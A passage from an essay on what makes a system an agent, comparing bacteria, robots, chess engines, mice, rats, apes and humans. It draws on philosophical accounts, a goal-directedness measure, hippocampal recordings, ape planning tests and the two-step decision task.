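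The third condition excludes the chess engine most directly. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that somebody else has fixed, as the engine does. They also want the agent to benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that affects whether it can continue, and the engine's moves have no such effect on it.

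It is less certain that the bacterium passes. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the organism is in, acts as an outside constraint on the organism. They also leave open how to classify a reflex. Their table therefore specifies chemotaxis that depends on the cell's metabolism. If a cell swims towards a chemical whether or not it can use that chemical, swimming is linked to staying alive through the cell's ancestry, not its present workings. Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* cites a review that found only a very noisy relation between how strongly a chemical attracts bacteria and how much it helps them grow. This suggests that the cell's need for food and the rule that steers it are less closely connected than the simple story implies, though chemotaxis may still be useful to the cell in other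 ways, such as spreading into new places.

### Working out what matters

Jaeger and colleagues go further than Barandiaran and colleagues, claiming that only organisms are true agents and that what organisms do is not fundamentally computation. Their argument concerns a step that the selection definition leaves out, which is deciding what to consider before there is anything to calculate. The commuter compared only walking and the bus, but could also have borrowed a bicycle, rung a neighbour or stayed at home, and the neighbour's mood or a loose paving stone might have mattered as well as the rain.

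Jaeger and colleagues borrow a distinction from Leonard Savage between small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, and the large world in which organisms live. They argue, roughly, that an algorithm works only inside a small world, where somebody has specified the possible inputs, actions and goals. In the large world, there is no definite list of the features that might matter, and they share no property that a programmer could write down. A rule of thumb doesn't help, because using one requires knowing which features it applies to. A second algorithm that chose the features for the first would need a list of its own, and so would a third. Since organisms still pick out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they must do it in some way that no algorithm can completely capture.

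They add that nothing can be relevant to a system for which nothing is good or bad. This connects their argument with the norm of staying alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive. They think a program never has to work out what is relevant, because its makers have already done so.

The argument has a gap when applied to *E. coli*. As Desmond summarises the research, the cell has five main types of receptor for chemotaxis, which respond to certain amino acids, sugars, metal ions and oxygen. It can't add a sixth when its surroundings change. The individual cell therefore works within a fixed list, as a program does, and its list came from natural selection. If an inherited list stops the regress for a bacterium, a list from a programmer should also stop it for a program. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that evolution has no fixed list of possibilities to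 search, so it isn't an algorithm either. That may be true, but it is a claim about evolution and doesn't show that a single cell does anything non-computable while looking for sugar.

The step from what no theory can do to what an organism does has a similar problem. An organism doesn't need a complete theory of what is relevant in every possible situation, even if perhaps nobody could write one. It only has to notice enough of what matters, often enough, and Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that no chosen path is optimal.

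Jaeger and colleagues take a second argument from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. The parts of a cell that make other parts are themselves made by the cell. Enzymes, for example, help to produce more enzymes. Rosen conjectured that no algorithmic model could completely capture a system with this circular organisation. If he was right, the thesis that every physical process is computable is false. But a program could still behave as flexibly as a cell without completely modelling one. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can simulate aspects of what organisms do.

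### Lawnmowers and hurricanes

Other writers on organisms deny that pursuing goals makes something an agent. Desmond's example is a robot lawnmower, which behaves in a goal-directed way although its behaviour comes from its designers. The biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in 1961 that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it has been "programmed", and Desmond takes the comparison seriously. If an organism's behaviour $B$ is a function of what it senses, $B=f(\Gamma)$, and natural selection explains why it responds that way, then the organism causes its behaviour no more than the lawnmower does. Goal-directed behaviour therefore doesn't distinguish an agent from a thing that merely performs its function.

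This objection also applies to the selection definition. Desmond argues that once somebody has assigned the utilities and adopted the rule of maximising them, only calculation remains. For example, a law might require a judge to reduce a sentence by 25 per cent for three mitigating factors and by 30 per cent for four. The judge only applies the rule, because the lawmaker who wrote it has already done the deliberating.

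Desmond proposes that an organism acts as an agent when its inherited goals conflict and natural selection hasn't fixed which takes priority. For example, a hungry gazelle is feeding when a lion approaches. The gazelle has evolved both to eat when hungry and to flee predators, and which it does may depend on how good the grass is, how fast it can run and whether its young are nearby. If no inherited rule covers that combination, the gazelle itself chooses whether to stay or flee.

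*E. coli* may do something similar. When its receptors respond to conflicting signals, the cell sometimes pauses. Desmond leaves open whether this counts as agency, because nobody has yet done the detailed experiments that would show whether natural selection has fixed how a cell resolves such conflicts.

By this standard, though, programs might also qualify, since a chess network often has to move in positions that weren't in its training data. Training fixed the rule the network applies in those positions, but evolution and experience also fixed the nervous system that produced the gazelle's response. Desmond accepts that an agent's behaviour can be fully determined, so the difference between the gazelle and the network can't be that the gazelle's response was uncaused.

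Desmond also suggests that no set of commands could produce the behaviour of an organism with incomplete information, and cites a proof that certain planning problems of this kind are undecidable. The proof means that no program can find the best plan in every such problem. But a gazelle doesn't always find the best plan either, so the proof doesn't rule out a program that does as well as a gazelle.

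Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, look for agency in a system's structure. They think that something larger, which they call a field, surrounds a goal-directed thing and directs its movement. For example, polarised light in the sky directs a dung beetle away from the dung pile, and the beetle gets lost if its view of the sky is blocked. A system has agency to the extent that the directing fields are inside it. A rip current can carry a swimmer away from the shore, but a swimmer may also head that way to escape noisy children. In the second case, a large pattern of activity in the brain directs smaller motor centres, which direct the muscles. The more layers of direction a system contains, the more agency it can have.

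Babcock and McShea accept two surprising conclusions. The first is that a bacterium outside a food gradient has more agency than one inside it, because the gradient partly controls the one inside. The freer bacterium eventually starves, and they say that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency. The second is that a hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation directs the formation of the eye within it. They see no reason to restrict agency to living things.

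Their account measures how far a system's behaviour comes from inside it, which is useful to know about the bacterium. It doesn't measure whether the system has anything at stake or compares options. It also doesn't rule out programs. A delivery robot has layers of internal direction too if its route planner directs a steering program that directs the motors.

### Purposes from evolution

The disagreement suggests amending the selection definition to require that the criterion be the system's own. An *own purpose* is one that a system has by its nature, and a *derived purpose* is one that it has only because a maker or user gave it. The amendment would exclude the chess engine and the forecasting thermostat, though both compare futures. It would still exclude the bacterium, which compares nothing, so anyone who wants to call the bacterium an agent has to drop the requirement to compare futures.

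Daniel Dennett objected to this way of dividing organisms from machines in a 1980s essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. He imagines somebody who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, the person builds a robot that can move it, find energy and avoid unforeseeable dangers. The robot will have to make plans and deal with other robots that need the same resources. However clever it becomes, all its purposes derive from the wish of the person inside.

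Dennett then points out that, on a familiar view of evolution, organisms are in the same position, because natural selection built their bodies as vehicles for preserving genes and passing them on. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because it exists to protect a sleeper, then an animal's purposes are merely derived too, and so are a person's. He concludes that people do have real purposes, since derived purposes are as real as any.

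One reply is that natural selection, unlike the robot's owner, has no purposes to pass on. This is a fair objection to the word "derived". But it also means that purposes can arise from a process that has none, which makes it harder to insist that they could never arise in a machine.

A better reply is to explain a purpose by what a system is now rather than by its history. Suppose molecules in a pond happened to form an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell. The copy would have no ancestors and would not be a product of natural selection, but it would need sugar as much as any other cell, and that need would give it a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues explain norms this way. Dennett's story doesn't refute their account, because a robot in good repair may have nothing of its own at stake in protecting the sleeper.

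However, evolved behaviour doesn't always help the organism stay alive. Pacific salmon swim up rivers, spawn and die. A norm of staying alive can't explain that journey, but Dennett's comparison easily can, since the behaviour passes on the salmon's genes. People who think organisms have purposes of their own have to say either that the salmon isn't acting as an agent when it swims upstream, which is hard to believe, or that an organism can have norms of its own besides survival. If they choose the second option, they need another explanation of what makes those norms the organism's own.

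A system can have a purpose derived from people and still have purposes of its own. Drug companies use genetically modified *E. coli* to make human insulin. The cells have that purpose only because people gave it to them, but they still have to feed and repair themselves. Showing that a machine has a derived purpose therefore isn't enough to rule it out as an agent, because one also has to show that it has no purpose of its own.

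### A self-repairing robot and a courier

A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low looks after itself in a small way. If it doesn't reach the dock, it stops, but its owner can recharge and restart it a year later. A bacterium that goes without energy for long enough falls apart and can't be restarted. A flat battery doesn't threaten the vacuum as starvation threatens a bacterium, because the vacuum's body lasts whether or not it does anything.

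A better test would be a robot whose parts wear out within weeks, and which makes replacements from materials it needs those same parts to collect. Barandiaran and colleagues define an autonomous system as a network in which every process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. They define an agent as an autonomous system that also adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help maintain itself, and they say explicitly that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The robot would fit their definition even if a company had built it to inspect undersea cables.

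If the robot also ran a planning program that compared what would follow from mending a wheel, looking for metal or resting, it would meet the amended selection definition. Nobody has built a robot that makes all its own parts, but nothing in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition rules one out. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably object, but they say that real motivation can come only from a system's fragility, and this robot would be fragile. They would therefore have to base their objection on the claim that organisms do something non-computable.

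People pose the opposite problem, because they often act for purposes that aren't their own. A courier takes a parcel across town without knowing what is in it, and cares whether it arrives only as far as the job requires. The sender supplied the destination, the deadline and the reason for the trip. The courier is still an agent, since he compares routes, avoids a blocked road and is to blame if he loses the parcel. An agent's criterion therefore doesn't have to originate with the agent.

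The natural answer is that the courier has adopted the sender's purpose for reasons of their own, such as wages. Barandiaran and colleagues say something similar about social norms. These may come from outside, but the individual internalises them, succeeds or fails by them, and feels some effect of the result. A chess engine gets no wages and feels no effect when it loses, so this answer distinguishes it from the courier.

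But not everybody who serves another's end gets something back. A lifeboat volunteer may go out in a storm for strangers, knowing that the crew could drown. This is as clear a case of acting for a purpose as one could find, and the norm can't be the volunteer's survival. Barandiaran and colleagues have room for such cases because they don't limit self-maintenance to the body. A person also has habits and a socially constructed identity, and these can sustain themselves and generate norms of their own. The volunteer who stayed at home might no longer be the person the village knew. (One could say instead that a purpose is one's own if one can revise it, but a bacterium would then have none.)

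This broader account makes it easier for a machine to qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that robots could be useful for studying norms that come from maintaining patterns of behaviour instead of a metabolism. A robot that had self-sustaining habits, and adjusted its behaviour to preserve them, could then have norms of its own even if it didn't make its own parts.

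## An animal in a maze and the measurement of goals

A mouse starves if it finds no food, so anyone who thinks a bacterium has a purpose of its own should think a mouse does too. It is harder to find out whether the mouse chooses among possible futures. Unlike a chess engine, a mouse has no code to read, so the evidence has to come from its behavior and brain activity.

### Scoring a mouse at a fork

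Suppose a mouse stands at a fork with two arms. On each trial, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which arm gets a piece of cheese, and the mouse can smell where it is. If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, it seems to be after it, and if it goes there eight times in ten, it still does, but less clearly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this impression as how much better one can predict the mouse's choices by assuming that it pursues the cheese than by assuming that it turns at random.

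To calculate it, one first needs a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. It would be too strict to predict that such a mouse never errs, so MacDermott and colleagues use a whole family of predictions, from hopeless to perfect. If cheese has a utility of +1 and no cheese has a utility of −1, each prediction in the family gives the probability of turning towards the cheese as

$$q=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

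When $\beta$ is 0, the mouse turns at random, and as $\beta$ grows, $q$ approaches 1. Of all the predictions with the same rate of success, this is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its success. (This is why they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.)

The score uses whichever prediction in the family fits the mouse best. If the mouse really turns towards the cheese with probability $p$, the best fit is $q=p$, and the score in bits is

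$$G(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A mouse that always takes the cheese side scores 1 bit. One that takes it 80 per cent of the time scores 1 − 0.26 − 0.46, or about 0.28 bits, and one that takes it half the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are 0.69 for the perfect mouse and 0.19 for the 80 per cent mouse.

The score measures evidence per choice, not the probability that the mouse has a goal. Ten trials with eight turns towards the cheese give about 2.8 bits of evidence in total. A mouse that takes the cheese side 80 per cent of the time is about seven times as likely to produce that record as one that turns at random. After a hundred trials with eighty turns towards the cheese, it is over 200 million times as likely to produce the record. A score of 0.28 can therefore add up to overwhelming evidence that the cheese affects the mouse's choices.

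Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same predictions. The maximum score does rise with the number of forks, reaching 10 bits for ten forks like this one, so a clever mouse in a small maze can score less than a mediocre one in a large maze. A mouse that always avoids the cheese at a single fork also scores 1 bit, because its turns are just as far from random. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

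When a system's goal is unknown, one can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a grid of 40 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the edge. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still moved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when their program had to find a utility function itself, the score stayed high with the larger goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so it looked strongly directed at that square alone, a narrower goal than the one it was optimising.

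### Two mice with the same score

One mouse turns towards whichever nostril picks up the stronger smell of cheese, while another imagines being in each arm and chooses the one where it imagines eating. If both always reach the cheese, both score 1 bit, because the formula contains nothing about the mouse except $p$. For the same reason, the two noughts-and-crosses programs that make identical moves get the same score, although one searches ahead and the other reads a table. The score therefore doesn't measure how a system chooses its actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and suggest that we might eventually learn more by looking inside a system than by watching it.

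MacDermott and colleagues based their measure on prediction because they follow Daniel Dennett's view of mental states. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three levels at which Dennett says one can study a system. From the *physical stance*, one would predict the mouse's turn from its nerves and muscles. From the *design stance*, one would ask how its parts are arranged and what they are for, and expect a nose that evolved to find food to lead it to food. From the *intentional stance*, one would say that the mouse wants the cheese and believes that the cheese is on the left. Under the as-if reading of the selection definition, as in Dennett's view, this last description is acceptable if it helps to predict what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues add a scale for how much it helps.

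The scale does not distinguish ability from interest, although people ordinarily do. A mouse with a blocked nose might follow the smell as well as it can and still go wrong one time in five. It would score 0.28 bits, the same as a mouse with a perfect nose that doesn't bother with the cheese one time in five.

The score also depends on which variable one measures. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for cheese, but it scores 1 bit for being in the left arm. Every system that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. If the cheese always lies under a lamp, a mouse that follows light looks exactly like one that follows cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do in their test for agents, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

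It is harder to tell what the mouse wants when one thing is a means to another. Suppose the mouse cares only about a full stomach, and its turn affects its stomach only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for cheese as for a full stomach. So we can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake or to fill its stomach.

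### No cheese, a black hole and mozzarella

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take these difficulties much further. They first remove the cheese from the maze. Every way of moving is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that pursues cheese. They infer that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would count as directed at anything it cannot influence.

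MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a note, but point out that 0 is then the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This is a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because if every behaviour scores 0, none counts as evidence. The example does show that the measure can be too strict. A mouse that spends an hour checking every corner where it used to find cheese is plainly looking for cheese, yet it scores 0. The experimenter would have to include some trials with cheese in the maze, so that searching can succeed.

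In a subtler case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as collecting black holes depends on how one sets up the model, because its moves lead through different states. Under the formula, the mouse still scores 0 if utility depends only on ending up in the hole, since every value of $\beta$ then predicts random turns. If the modeller instead assigns more utility to arriving sooner, a mouse that takes the short way can score above 0 for the same behaviour.

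Their most serious objection is that a goal can always be described more finely. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, mozzarella, or just not to be hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? If a description of the goal consists of the statements $p_1,\dots,p_n$, one can always add another statement $p_{n+1}$ and ask which description is right. In a maze that contains only cheddar, "get cheddar", "get cheese" and "get food" all receive the same score. Putting cheddar in one arm and mozzarella in the other would help distinguish the first description from the other two, but finer questions would always remain.

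This is partly just the usual problem that a limited set of observations fits many hypotheses. There can still be a right answer, as with a chess engine, whose scoring function defines exactly what it values. But with the mouse, there may be nothing further to discover. A person who asks for a coffee may not have a size in mind until asked, and similarly there may be nothing in the mouse that settles whether it wants mozzarella in particular.

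Rajcic and Søgaard add that other agents complicate the calculation. If two mice race for one piece of cheese, the best turn for each depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to distrust a score from a crowded maze, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the mice have goals.

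Looking for goals inside a system is difficult too. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They argue that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, so one shouldn't expect to find a goal written down inside. The experiment is fairly weak evidence for this, because running each network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which it had learned. It does show that raw weights are a poor place to look. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings by El-Gaby and colleagues in which cells in mouse brains tracked progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing the goal itself.

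They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. They accept such measures as tools in suitable settings, provided that researchers make the assumptions explicit.

### Four choices before the verdict

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues applied to the bacterium, but split the last one into two properties, having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that each of the resulting four properties requires a choice before anyone can say whether a system has it. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

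Individuality requires a boundary. Abel and colleagues use Niels Bohr's example of someone holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around an entire neural network or only around its last few layers, and the choice affects quantities such as the best policy.

Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires a list of the variables in the causal account. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Tests meant to make this distinction exact give different answers for different lists of variables, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own test.

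The problem that Rajcic and Søgaard describe is more extreme for goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values every outcome at 0. Separating meaningful goals from silly ones therefore requires a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking, as Dennett does, whether the description is useful.

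Whether something adapts depends on what counts as a change. Suppose a mouse always turns toward the smell of cheese. Its turns change with the location of the smell, so its behavior adapts even though its rule never changes. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

They conclude that we can determine whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say it still needs a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof.

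### Relative, but to what

A score can be relative and still have a correct value, just as a passenger on a train can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to the seat. Given the fork, the two options and the utilities, a mouse that takes the cheese side 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and anyone who gets 0.5 has miscalculated. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion therefore counts against saying that the mouse is goal-directed to some degree without specifying a goal, but not against saying how well a particular goal predicts its turns.

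The comparison with speed fails in one respect, because nobody has a rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another. Physicists have such a rule for speed, so two observers who measure different speeds for a train can check whether their measurements are consistent. If one researcher says that a thermostat is an agent and another says that it isn't, they may be describing the same facts in different frames, or one of them may be wrong, and Abel and colleagues don't provide a way to tell.

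Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling them relative. A choice is arbitrary if there is no reason to make it one way rather than another. But drawing the boundary around the whole mouse makes prediction much easier than drawing it around the front half and a patch of floor, which would require keeping track of everything that passes between the two halves of the mouse. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose frames by their power to predict or explain, so it would be more accurate to say that there are several good frames and a great many bad ones.

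On the process reading, the frame matters less than it seems to. If a mouse's brain compares two arms before the mouse turns, drawing the boundary to exclude the brain only makes the comparison part of the surroundings. Researchers still have to decide which brain activity represents an arm, and with a loose enough definition they could find comparisons anywhere. A careful definition can rule them out in some cases. If the experimenter changes what lies at the end of an arm but not how it smells, nothing changes inside the mouse that follows its nostrils, while something does change inside the mouse that imagines the outcomes, provided it has learned of the change. That difference exists whichever mouse we call an agent, so agency is relational but still real.

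### Rats at the choice point

McCarthy described what a comparison might look like in a frog's brain, although he doubted that frogs compare anything. Suppose that one area of the brain responds to the taste of a fly with a pattern that depends on the kind of fly, and that the same area responds weakly when the frog merely sees one. If a frog that saw two flies showed first one pattern and then the other, and then consistently caught the kind it preferred, McCarthy would accept that it had compared them.

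Researchers have found something similar in rats. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a certain place. Once researchers have mapped which cells fire where, they can infer a location from the firing. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this with rats running on mazes with T-shaped choices. As a rat made its decision, the reconstructed location moved ahead of it down one path and then down the other. The location went ahead of the rat more than behind it.

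Rats also stop at such points and turn their heads back and forth between the options, as if they were making up their minds. Psychologists have called this vicarious trial and error since the 1930s. According to *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*, rats do this before they know where the reward is and do it less afterwards. They also do it when the experimenter moves the reward to the other arm. This is what one would expect if they paused to compare options, since a rat that has learned a reliable habit no longer needs to compare them. But according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, the head movements may be related to deliberation without being the same thing.

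Later recordings showed that the hippocampus can represent the possible paths while the rat keeps moving. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found hippocampal activity that alternated between two upcoming paths, representing one in each cycle of about 125 milliseconds.

It is less clear that this activity determines the rat's choice. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point but didn't appear to control directly which path they took. Nautilus' *In Brain Waves Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* reports that some cycles included the possibility of turning back, which the rat had no obvious need to consider. Kay took this to mean that the hippocampus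 isn't simply predicting what comes next, and that the cycles may be a general way of relating the things it can represent. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision making during navigation by freely moving rats* (Gobbo et al., 2022) describes the role of related hippocampal activity in decisions as actively debated.

Experiments that damage the hippocampus come closer to showing cause and effect. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with such damage chose less accurately in a task that required keeping track of a moving reward. But the hippocampus also stores what a rat knows about places, so these rats may have chosen badly because they had lost that knowledge rather than the ability to look ahead along possible routes.

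Representing two paths is also different from ranking them. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports that the cells fired differently for two routes to the same goal, so they represented the route rather than the goal. Something else in the brain would have to supply the value of each path. The test that Leela's network still needs would help here too. An experimenter could make the food in one arm less attractive and check whether the rat turns the other way after sweeps of place-cell activity have represented both arms. If researchers could also change the choice by interrupting one of the two sweeps, there would be a strong case that the rat chooses by comparing the paths. The recordings so far are good evidence that rats represent predicted futures, but much weaker evidence that they choose by comparing them.

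### Six baffles and a paddle box

McCarthy's experiment for apes relies only on behaviour. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could work out the result of each move. With a single baffle, however, it could also simply learn which way to push for each setting of the baffle.

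McCarthy therefore adds more baffles. Six baffles, each set in one of two ways, give 2⁶ = 64 settings. The ape trains on 32 of these and then faces the other 32. An ape that guessed would get 24 or more of the new settings right in only about one of every 285 attempts at the full set of 32, so a high score would mean that it had learned something general. McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape can predict the successive bounces. This conclusion also depends on the layout. If the last baffle alone decided who got the prize, the ape could ignore the other five, so the experimenter would have to rule out shortcuts like this.

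*A novel test of planning ability* (Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell, 2013) describes a box with eight paddles on three levels and four exits at the bottom, only one of them open. A piece of food sat on one paddle. In the simplest trials, which are very close to McCarthy's lever and baffles, the ape had only to tip that paddle left or right, and the food then slid down over any tilted paddles below it. Of nine bonobos and orangutans, only Amos, an orangutan, did better than guessing, with 24 successes in 38 trials.

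That seems to count against foresight in apes, but the result is hard to interpret. In some of these trials the food started on the bottom level, with no other paddles in its way, and Amos was still the only ape to beat chance. An inability to follow a series of bounces can't explain why the others failed those trials. Four of the nine tended to tip the food to the same side whatever the setting.

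In harder trials, the apes had to set one or two other paddles before touching the one with the food. They solved 7 of 293 trials that needed one such move and none of 209 that needed two. Usually they tipped the food straight away. Tecwyn and colleagues suggest that the apes may have found it too hard to resist food they could see, or may not have understood what the tilted paddles did.

They then set all the paddles flat, so that an ape could move the food down one level at a time. Eight of ten apes now did better than chance on most kinds of trial, and an orangutan called Yuno succeeded in 47 of 48. An ape could do well without foresight by always tipping the food towards the open exit. But Tecwyn noticed that orangutans sometimes tipped it away from the exit and brought it round by another route, which such a simple rule would not produce.

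Other studies have been more favourable. Voelter and Call (2014) gave apes and children a vertical maze in which traps blocked some of the gaps between levels. Younger apes and five-year-olds planned up to two steps ahead, and four-year-olds only one. In *Hardly habitual*, chimpanzees and gorillas got a reward by pulling four straws out of a device. When the experimenters changed the device so that pulling two was enough, all but one of the apes switched on their first attempt, although pulling four still worked. They had no chance to learn the shorter method by trial and error on the changed device, so it is at least plausible that they foresaw the result of each method.

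Dennett calls animals that can try out actions in their heads Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, because their hypotheses can die in their place. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* uses the term but cautions that many famous feats of animal problem-solving in earlier research have other possible explanations, such as ordinary trial and error or a chain of separately learned steps.

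Failures should be interpreted with the same caution. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave children and young adults a problem modelled on one that wild chimpanzees had met, in which they needed two tools to get a reward. The adults solved it, but they too struggled to pick out both tools before using either.

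## A person making a decision

Adults are easier to study than apes or mice in one respect, because an experimenter can explain a task to them and ask afterwards how they chose. Their answers aren't always accurate, so most of the evidence comes from changing the task and watching what they do.

### Thinking about the future

In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) make the broadest case that people fit the selection definition. They call the representation of possible futures *prospection* and treat it as central to the human mind. In their view, a person faces branching possible futures, each with a value attached, and picks an action in light of needs and goals. Past experience supplies information about these futures but doesn't push the person towards one of them.

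They argue against an older tradition in psychology, which holds that a person's history, circumstances and drives determine what they do, much as forces determine the path of a particle. They quote William James, who wrote in 1890 that "Not one man in a billion, when taking his dinner, ever thinks of utility". Some of their evidence comes from rats that had learned to turn left for food. After brain surgery made them unable to turn left, the rats reached the food by turning 270° to the right, so they had evidently learned more than a movement.

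Baumeister and Vohs (2016) report that people think about the future two or three times as often as they think about the past, and that they often think about the past for what it implies about the future. This shows that people think ahead a great deal, but it shows less about how they choose, because someone can spend an evening dreading an exam without comparing any options.

People may also think in a different order from the one in the selection definition, which starts with the available actions. According to *Pragmatic Prospection* (Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen, 2016), people first imagine what they want to happen, usually with some optimism, and then work out how to bring it about. Someone who pictures a week by the sea and then looks for a way to afford it has thought about the future, but may never have compared it with a week in the mountains.

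Seligman and colleagues also speculate that prospection explains what is free about free will. *Prospection by Any Other Name?* (2013) replies that thinking about the future is important but fully consistent with determinism, and even with automatic processes, so it does little to explain free will. This reply seems right, because prospection requires so little. Seligman and colleagues say that one can understand it minimally as producing and evaluating statements of the form "if X, then Y", which a chess engine also does.

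### A choice between two symbols

The two-step task tests whether people use such statements when they choose. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave it to 17 people, who each did 201 trials. A trial began with a choice between two Tibetan characters, A and B. A led to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and to a pink screen otherwise, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly during the experiment.

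Trials where a character leads to its less usual screen help show how a person is choosing. Suppose somebody picks A, lands on the pink screen and wins. A person who simply repeats whatever choice won will pick A again. A person who works out where each character leads is more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to the pink screen. If the win raises the estimated value of the pink screen by 0.2, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

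Psychologists call the strategy that works out where each choice leads *model-based* and the one that repeats what paid *model-free*. Daw and colleagues assumed that each person gives every option a mixture of two values,

$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a)$$

and estimated the weight $w$ from the choices. The median was 0.39, so past reward counted for rather more than foresight. The sign of model-based choice was positive in 10 of the 17 people, and 7 of those 10 also showed a clear effect of reward alone.

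Even the model-free part may meet the selection definition, if the number it stores for each option counts as a prediction, as the chess network's scores did. But Daw and colleagues also found that people tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had been rewarded, and this tendency doesn't meet the definition on any reading that requires a comparison.

The figure of 39 per cent may be a poor guide to what people can do. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) report in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people with fuller instructions made mainly model-based choices. Their post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they replaced the task's abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects, because participants had behaved in ways that neither strategy could explain. To their surprise,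 all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. They argue that someone who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look like someone who partly plans and partly repeats.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022), by contrast, told people almost nothing about the task at first. They used a simpler version, with circles on a screen and the arrow keys, and only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers were using a model-based strategy in the third session of 300 trials. They then explained the task to 41 of the others, and 21 of these began to plan, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation. They also tested whether the early choices could have come from planning with a wrong model, but the three wrong models they tried fitted the choices worse than model-free learning did.

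In the first session, people pressed the second key after about 399 milliseconds when the circle that usually followed their first choice lit up, and after 514 when the other one did. They were ready for the likely result of their first choice, although there was no reliable sign that they had considered that result when choosing. People can therefore predict a result without using the prediction to choose, which was also the worry about Leela's network.

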